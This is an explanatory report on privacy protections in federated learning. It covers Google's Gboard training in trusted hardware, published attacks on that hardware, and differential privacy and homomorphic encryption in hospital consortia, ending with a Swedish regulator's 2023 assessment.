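The key service and the training program both run in trusted execution environments. The processor encrypts their memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it, and signs a report of which software is running. Checking this report is called remote attestation. Google uses AMD's and Intel's versions of this technology, SEV-SNP and TDX.

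The policy contains the whole training program, so outsiders can read how it adds the noise. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the program stops with an error if $\rho$ would exceed 0.58. If Google could restart training from an old round at will, it could collect several results for that round, each with different noise, and average the noise away. The key service prevents this by recording the latest release and letting a crashed program resume only from that point or later.

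Google can still supply unpublished inputs while the program runs, such as settings or proprietary rules for processing each person's data. An auditor has to work out from the published program whether those inputs could weaken the guarantee. The decryption keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

### Measured gains

The new system's main gain comes from spacing out the uses of each upload as widely as possible, which reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. For an English-language model with cohorts of 6,500, it needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 to reach a $\rho$ of 0.232 after 5,000 rounds, while the old system would have needed 9.54.

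Daly and colleagues then compared an English model from the new system with the production model, giving each to 3.5 million devices. The new model's $\rho$ was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the production model. Under the conversion Xu and colleagues used, $\varepsilon$ falls from just over 7 to below 4.5. People typed equally fast with both models and changed the keyboard's suggestions about equally often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

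The new system also used data from more people to train the model. When the old system trained the Japanese model, 20.5 million available phones received no work, and 6.5 million received some but could not finish it, for example because their owners unplugged them. In the new system, a phone only had to prepare and upload its examples, so interruptions rarely mattered.

These results show that Google could cut the privacy budget to a third without making typing worse. They are weaker evidence that the new models are more accurate, because the live test found no difference in typing and Daly and colleagues tried only one configuration per model. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 10 million parameters.

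The same noise might give a stronger guarantee if the system hid from Google which uploads each round uses, because uncertainty about who took part would itself protect users.

### Which attacks the change removes

In the new system, an honest-but-curious operator sees only encrypted uploads and results that already contain noise, so it receives nothing it could invert. In the old system, the operator received individual updates for most language models. Even with secure aggregation, the old server saw the exact sum before adding noise, so a rare word could still stand out.

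The change also defeats most attacks by a malicious server. Google can no longer send different models to different phones, because phones no longer train. If the operator found a way to start training from an altered model that made one person's data dominate the sum, clipping would still limit that person's contribution to a length of $C$. With a multiplier of 5.16, the noise in each entry would be about five times larger than $C$, which would hide the contribution even if the attacker could concentrate all of it in one entry.

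Fake devices do not help the operator either, because one program adds all of the noise, regardless of how many uploads are genuine. An operator who faked all but one device in a cohort could subtract the fake uploads, but the remaining person's update would still contain the full noise.

Membership inference on the released models remains possible, but only within the limits of the differential privacy guarantee. An $\varepsilon$ of around 4 restricts it meaningfully, but this guarantee is much weaker than the $\varepsilon$ of 1 that counts as strong.

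### What users have to trust instead

All of these protections depend on the sealed hardware, whose security researchers have repeatedly broken. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, which describes a related system for collecting statistics, says that the system's guarantees hold only if hardware from AMD, Intel and others works correctly.

Some of the attacks need only software:

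- *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious host can reroute the memory traffic of AMD's security processor to a device the attacker controls. The machine passes its start-up checks although critical protections were never set up. The host can then read and change protected memory, or forge attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* exploits the way AMD processors predict where data is in their cache. Privileged software can use it to recover data from protected virtual machines.

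Other attacks need physical access to the server. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap circuit board that makes the memory silently discard new data, and they say it takes minutes to install. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, because the encryption protects the data's authenticity but doesn't ensure that it is up to date. They used this to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. An earlier physical attack, TEE.fail, extracted private signing keys by monitoring the connection to the memory. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD called such attacks out of scope and said it did not plan to provide a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel also considers them out of scope, and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in practice.

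Forged attestation is especially serious for Google's design, because the key service uses attestation to decide which machines may decrypt the uploads. In principle, an attacker who could forge a report could pass off an ordinary machine as a sealed one, obtain the keys and read the data. None of these researchers attacked Google's system. The access policy can require a minimum version of AMD's security firmware, which lets Google exclude machines that lack a fix for a software flaw. A version requirement does not protect against physical attacks that the manufacturers do not intend to fix.

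Excluding physical attacks makes less sense here than it does for a company that rents servers and trusts the cloud provider's staff not to tamper with them, because this system is supposed to protect users from the operator, and Google controls its own data centres. The new design protects users well against an operator that only looks at what it receives, or that can change only software outside the sealed hardware, but much less well against one willing to attack the hardware.

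A successful attack on the new hardware would also reveal more than one on the old server, because the attacker could read the training examples directly instead of having to invert updates. However, the old server's operator could see the updates without breaking into anything.

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a statistics-collection system that combines cryptographic aggregation with sealed hardware, so that users depend less on any single protection. Applying this to training would be harder, because computing a gradient is much more complicated than adding numbers.

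Users still rely on the phone's software, which Google writes, to check the log and encrypt the data correctly. Publishing the server's programs makes misconduct easier to discover, but only if outsiders read them.

### Apple and Meta

Phones in Meta's system, Papaya, still compute gradients and upload them. According to Daly and colleagues, the server combines the updates inside Intel SGX, an older form of sealed hardware, so the operator does not receive them individually. Each phone can train and report without waiting for the rest of a cohort. The published description dates from 2022, so the current system may differ.

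Apple has used federated learning, with training data kept on the phone, for Siri's personalised speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. Talwar and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, propose a way for a server to learn noisy totals from many devices without seeing what each one sent. *Federated Learning in Practice*, by Daly and colleagues, lists this among methods that divide aggregation between parties assumed not to collude. The design shows what Apple's researchers consider workable, but not which Apple models use the method.

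Both companies also run sealed servers for phone users, which serve finished models instead of training new ones. Apple's is called Private Cloud Compute, and Meta's, for WhatsApp, is called Private Processing. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a weakness affecting Meta's service, in which a phone can verify a genuine sealed server but then encrypt its data for a different, compromised machine. This attack may not work on training data from Google's phones, because they encrypt it with a key from the key service instead of sending it over a live connection to the training server.

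An attacker who broke Papaya's sealed hardware would obtain individual updates but would still have to invert them. Inversion would probably be feasible for text but much harder for modern image models.

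## Protections in institution-scale systems

Gboard can add a lot of noise because each round averages updates from thousands of phones, which reduces the noise's effect on the model. A consortium of five hospitals has too few participants for this, and noise strong enough to hide a whole hospital's contribution would ruin the model. Institutions that use differential privacy therefore usually protect individual records. Many rely on encryption or contracts.

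### Why noise cannot hide one hospital among five

Suppose five hospitals train together for 100 rounds, and want to hide each hospital as well as Google hid each phone in its US English model with secure aggregation, at a $\rho$ of 0.25. Every hospital takes part in every round, and each round costs $1/(2z^2)$, so the noise multiplier $z$ must satisfy

$$\frac{100}{2z^2} = 0.25, \qquad z \approx 14$$

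Dividing by five leaves noise of about 2.8 $C$ in every entry of the average update, while the whole update has a length of at most $C$. In a model with a million parameters, the noise is about 2,800 times as long as the longest possible update. Some of the noise cancels out over 100 rounds, but the ratio is still about 280.

With much less noise, the guarantee becomes meaningless. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000 to 1,000,000 for hiding a whole participant when five take part in each round. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also objects that institutions in different states or countries may legally need different levels of protection, while a single guarantee for the whole consortium forces the same level on all of them.

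### Protecting single records

The usual alternative is for each hospital to add noise while it trains:

1. The hospital draws a random batch of its records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
2. It clips each gradient to a length of at most $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds noise with a standard deviation of $zC$ to every entry, and divides by the batch size.
4. It takes a training step with the result, repeats the process, and sends its update.

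Each record now plays the role that a phone plays in Gboard. With a batch of 1,000 records and a $z$ of 1, the noise in the average is 0.001 $C$, about the same as with Google's 6,500 phones. Picking the batches at random strengthens the guarantee for records further, but sampling can't strengthen a guarantee for whole hospitals when the same five join every round.

The hospital adds differential privacy noise before anything leaves its computers, so the guarantee holds against the server, the other members and anyone who later receives the model. It holds even if a malicious server alters the model, because clipping limits how much each record can contribute, whatever the model. Each repeated query uses up more of the same privacy budget.

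Each hospital can also choose its own $\varepsilon$ independently. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* calls this silo-specific sample-level privacy. *Cross-silo Federated Learning with Record-level Personalized Differential Privacy* (2024) gives every record its own $\varepsilon$, so one patient can have more protection than another.

The method works poorly for small sites. With a batch of 50 records, the same $z$ produces 20 times as much noise in the average as with a batch of 1,000. One researcher whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed described datasets in their field of "dozens of maybe low hundreds per institution". Sites of this size need the protection most, because their updates combine the fewest records, but their updates also become the noisiest.

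### What a record-level guarantee leaves exposed

*DP-BREM* (2023) recommends record-level privacy for institutions on the assumption that each record is one person's data. A patient with forty scans has forty times the $\varepsilon$, and the allowance $\delta$ grows even faster. If each record has a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$, a patient with $k$ records has only

$$\Big(k\varepsilon,\ \ \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big)\Big)$$

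If the guarantee for each record has an $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, a patient with ten records has an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$, the allowance for failure, of 0.13. More careful accounting gives better figures, but the protection still weakens with each record the patient has.

A hospital can limit one patient's influence on the model by using only a few records per patient. But if the patient also has records at another hospital, neither hospital knows the total unless they compare patient lists, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary. *ULDP-FL* (2023) presents what it describes as the first known training method to protect a person whose records span several institutions.

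Facts about the institution as a whole, such as a hospital's mix of patients or a bank's fraud rate, can also remain visible. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 records in a batch have a certain diagnosis, and an attacker wants to know whether the number is closer to 300 or 100. The difference is 200 records, and the noise is only large enough to hide one or a few.

Businesses care about keeping figures such as fraud rates private. One of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees, who built a fraud detection prototype, had to use typical industry fraud rates because even the company they were working with would not disclose its own.

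### What the noise costs

*A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* also tested record-level noise, which brought $\varepsilon$ down to single or low double digits. The model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, hardly changed. But its F1 score, which combines the share of deaths the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, dropped noticeably. When deaths are rare, AUC can be high even if most alarms are false, so it understates the loss in performance. Training also took several times longer.

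*A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) used an $\varepsilon$ of about 13.4, at a $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, to keep its model clinically useful, with about 6,000 records at each institution. Gboard's model for Portugal had almost the same $\varepsilon$, 13.69, but a far smaller $\delta$, and its guarantee covered everything on a person's phone rather than a single record.

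Noise reduced performance less in *An Enhanced Privacy-preserving Federated Few-shot Learning Framework for Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (2025). Four sites, each with 400 chest X-rays, trained a model to tell COVID-19 from healthy lungs. Accuracy was 0.817 at an $\varepsilon$ of 1, and at an $\varepsilon$ of 16 the precision (the share of positive results that were correct) was only 1% below the result without noise. The privacy budget presumably covers single images, because enough noise to hide one of the four sites would have reduced performance far more.

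The most detailed comparison comes from Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*. They split health-register records on 660,427 people among four Swedish counties and predicted who would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years. Training took 250 rounds of 20 local epochs. They used a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a small neural network with 66:

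| Training method | Neural network: AUC | Neural network: cases found | Logistic regression: AUC | Logistic regression: cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.672 | 16.6% | 0.670 | 20.5% |
| Federated, no added protection | 0.680 | 18.4% | 0.663 | 20.4% |
| Federated, with noise | 0.657 | 7.9% | 0.623 | 1.8% |
| Federated, with homomorphic encryption | 0.686 | 19.0% | 0.664 | 20.5% |

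The noise lowered the neural network's AUC by only 0.023, but the network identified fewer than half as many of the people who later fell ill, and the logistic regression identified almost none of them.

These results show little about record-level privacy, because Sharma and colleagues added noise to each site's finished update rather than to each record's gradient. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1 for the neural network and to 10,000 for the logistic regression, a value too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Even without noise, Stockholm's logistic regression update, 11 numbers computed from about 334,000 training records, was far too small for an attacker to reconstruct the patients, although it could reveal something about the county as a whole.

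### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers it cannot read. A toy version with no security shows the principle. Hospital A encrypts its update of 5 as $2^5 = 32$, and hospital B encrypts 7 as $2^7 = 128$. The server multiplies the two to get 4,096, or $2^{12}$, which the hospitals decrypt to 12, the sum. Real schemes also mix in randomness, so that only someone with the private key can undo the encryption.

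Sharma and colleagues used CKKS, an encryption scheme that works with fractions and introduces only tiny rounding errors. The sites encrypt their updates, the server adds them without decrypting anything, and the sites decrypt the total. The model was as accurate as without encryption. The server cannot read the sum, which secure aggregation would reveal. If the server altered the model to extract data, it could not read the updates it got back.

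In this design, every site has the same private key, so any site could give it to the server, which could then decrypt all the others' updates. A consortium can reduce this risk by splitting the key so that several members have to cooperate to decrypt anything.

People disagree about whether homomorphic encryption requires too much computation. Huang and colleagues expected institutions to prefer it to noise, because they have the computing resources and often cannot accept a loss of accuracy. Some of Kuo and colleagues' interviewees thought it required too much computation even to consider for training. Both views make sense because the amount of computation depends on model size, and Sharma and colleagues' models had at most 66 parameters while an image classifier has millions.

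Even the neural network's encrypted update took up 5.4 MB, about 20,000 times the size of 66 unencrypted numbers. Training the network took 17.7 hours with encryption and 10.5 without. Encrypting and decrypting added only about five seconds per site, and training with noise was almost as slow as training with encryption, so the small cloud machines that ran some of the sites may better explain the difference.

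### Which attacker each protection stops

Secure aggregation has less overhead than homomorphic encryption, but a small consortium needs to set a minimum number of participants in each round. With only two members, no minimum helps, because each can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. In a larger group, the minimum should count only members who will not collude, and it must still be met when a member misses a round.

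Trusted hardware can also run the aggregation, but as in Google's system, it is vulnerable to an operator with physical access to the machine. A consortium can at least place the server with a company that has no interest in the data, an option phone users do not have.

A contract cannot prevent an attack, but it can make one costly:

| Protection | Honest-but-curious server | Malicious server | Fellow member | Someone with only the finished model |
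|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level noise, added by each institution | Learns little about any one record | Learns little about any one record | Learns little about any one record | Learns little about any one record |
| Homomorphic encryption | Cannot read the updates | Cannot read them unless a member shares the key | Sees the exact total | Not affected |
| Secure aggregation with a minimum group | Sees only the sum | Can alter the model so that one record dominates the sum | Sees the sum of the others | Not affected |
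| Trusted hardware | Sees only the result | Must attack the hardware | Sees the exact total | Not affected |
| Contracts | Risks penalties | Risks penalties | Risks penalties | Affected only if the contract restricts who gets the model |

Only noise protects patients from the other members and from people who later use the model, and it can be combined with the other methods. If five hospitals add noise separately, the sum contains about 2.2 times as much noise as a single trusted party would need to add. Secure aggregation would let each hospital add less noise, and *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* lists this as a next step.

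### Trust and legal requirements in practice

Kuo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2025, eleven working on production systems and ten on prototypes. All 21 said their projects ran within existing relationships under legal contracts, which set out the training procedure, the data each member must supply, who may use the model, and the penalties for breaking the rules.

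Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator that combined the updates and handled contracts and new members. The coordinator was usually the institution leading the consortium, sometimes with help from a software platform. Unless encryption or secure aggregation hides the updates, that hospital or bank can study what every other member sends.

Hospitals could catch a server that sends them different models by comparing copies, but the interviews also cast doubt on this defence because it requires the hospitals to talk to one another. An interviewee from a financial company said that outside partners "really didn't want to have to talk to other clients" and dealt only with the coordinator. In larger consortia, an inner circle of experienced members makes the decisions and the rest follow.

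Several interviewees worked on homomorphic encryption or differential privacy, but others said they did not need such methods. One platform reassured its members by citing its accreditations, its governance specialist and a guarantee that no data leaves the institution, which is true only of the raw records.

Meeting legal requirements was a consistent obstacle. Privacy law varies between states and provinces, and every member's legal team has to approve the project. Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the 200 most-cited papers on cross-silo training and found that research concentrates on communication costs and differences between datasets, with little work on how to judge whether a system complies with the law.

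### Federations in health and finance

Published accounts of real federations tend to describe small pilots. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) describes a hospital that trained a model with two peer hospitals to predict readmissions. The shared model had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for one trained only on the hospital's own data. The hospital added noise to its statistical reports ($\varepsilon = 2$) and used sealed hardware for sensitive predictions such as HIV status, which slowed those predictions by less than 15%. Neither measure protects the updates that the three hospitals exchanged during training.

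The gain of 0.02 is about as much AUC as Sharma and colleagues' neural network lost to noise. The tasks and type of noise differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests why hospitals hesitate, since noise could cancel a member's entire gain from joining.

Sharma and colleagues' system ran over the public internet, but the counties did not operate it. Two of the four sites ran on the same research platform as the server, and the technology companies Solita and Mediconsult hosted the other two. The platform had held the full dataset before distributing the parts, so the server's operator could learn nothing new from the updates. Sharma and colleagues describe the system as a technical validation. It shows that the methods run on real networks but doesn't test whether a hospital's lawyers would approve them.

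Two earlier federations, described by Hoang, Fuhrman and colleagues (2023) in *Enabling End-to-End Secure Federated Learning in Biomedical Research on Heterogeneous Computing Environments*, had a more neutral coordinator because the server ran at the University of Illinois, which held none of the data. Argonne National Laboratory and the Broad Institute trained for 30 rounds on heart recordings, and the University of Chicago and an imaging archive trained for 40 rounds on chest X-rays. Members logged in with their institutional identities, which keeps out fake participants, and the software offered differential privacy as an option. Because each federation had only two sites, either site could have worked out the other's updates, but one site in each pair used public data.

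Federated learning is less developed in finance. In 2022, Huang and colleagues mentioned a partnership between WeBank, a Chinese online bank, and the insurer Swiss Re. Kuo and colleagues interviewed three people in finance. One had a system in production but had not yet harmonised data with outside companies. Another, whose project failed because the business side lost interest, expected the first major financial federation to come from two large banks. With only two participants, secure aggregation would not protect the banks from each other.

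### The Swedish pilot

In 2022 two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, were preparing to train a model that predicts whether a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) chose the project for its first regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it advises innovators on how data protection law applies to their plans.

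IMY's final report on the sandbox, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), describes a system in which two healthcare providers would each train a model on variables such as sex, age and length of stay. A central server would combine their weights and send the result back for more training. The providers tested the system without real patient data.

IMY thought that the law probably allowed each provider to train on its own patients. The harder question was whether sharing the weights disclosed patient data to the other provider. The providers themselves told IMY that a model might "remember" its training data, and IMY considered two attacks:

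- **Membership inference.** One provider feeds its own patients and invented ones into the shared model, and trains a second model to tell from the outputs which were in the training data. It then uses the second model to look for the other provider's patients. Everyone in the data had heart failure, so finding a person there reveals the diagnosis.
- **Model inversion.** The provider starts with a random record and changes its values until the shared model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY took such a record to be a likely member of the training data.

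The second attack is weaker than IMY implies, because a good model also gives a high probability to high-risk patients it has never seen. With only two members, either provider could also have isolated the other's weights by subtraction, which would have given it more information than either attack assumes.

The providers estimated that an attack would take specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. In its English summary, IMY called it "possible, albeit cumbersome". IMY therefore concluded that the providers could be disclosing personal data to each other, which requires a legal basis. Swedish law generally makes patient data secret, and IMY did not assess whether any exception applied. It did not prohibit the project, but it also did not confirm a legal basis for the sharing that federated learning depends on.

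IMY stressed that its conclusion did not apply to every form of federated learning. It suggested simpler models, less training, better security and differential privacy, but did not test them. *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning* followed up with experiments on textbook models and found fully homomorphic encryption promising. But encryption alone would not have answered IMY's objection, because both attacks come from a partner who can read the finished model.

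Valadi and colleagues, one of whom works at AI Sweden, write that the project ended without an extension because of IMY's finding. They describe the case as one of gradient inversion, but both of IMY's attacks use the shared model rather than inverting an update. Evidence that modern image models resist gradient inversion would therefore not have settled the matter, especially for a model trained on tables of patient data.

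Valadi and colleagues also say that the Swedish regulatory position has since shifted in favour of such technologies. IMY's tone has become warmer. Its report to the government, *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024*, lists two advantages of federated analysis: organisations need not share their data or gather it in one place. But the report also says that no technique protects people completely and that organisations must choose one case by case.

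In March 2026 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, published *Betrodda exekveringsmiljöer för uppkopplade fordon*, on processing data from connected vehicles in trusted hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, reports in *Sweden’s Data Protection Authority Issues Landmark GDPR Guidance on Trusted Execution Environments* that Volvo Group, Ericsson and the security company CanaryBit took part.

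Valadi and colleagues cite a government inquiry, SOU (2026), for the shift, not IMY. The inquiry found that federated learning protects privacy better than pooling data, but that organisations should combine it with other protections because it is hard to rule out that a model retains personal data. For the risk that sharing a model also shares personal data, the inquiry cites IMY's 2023 report.
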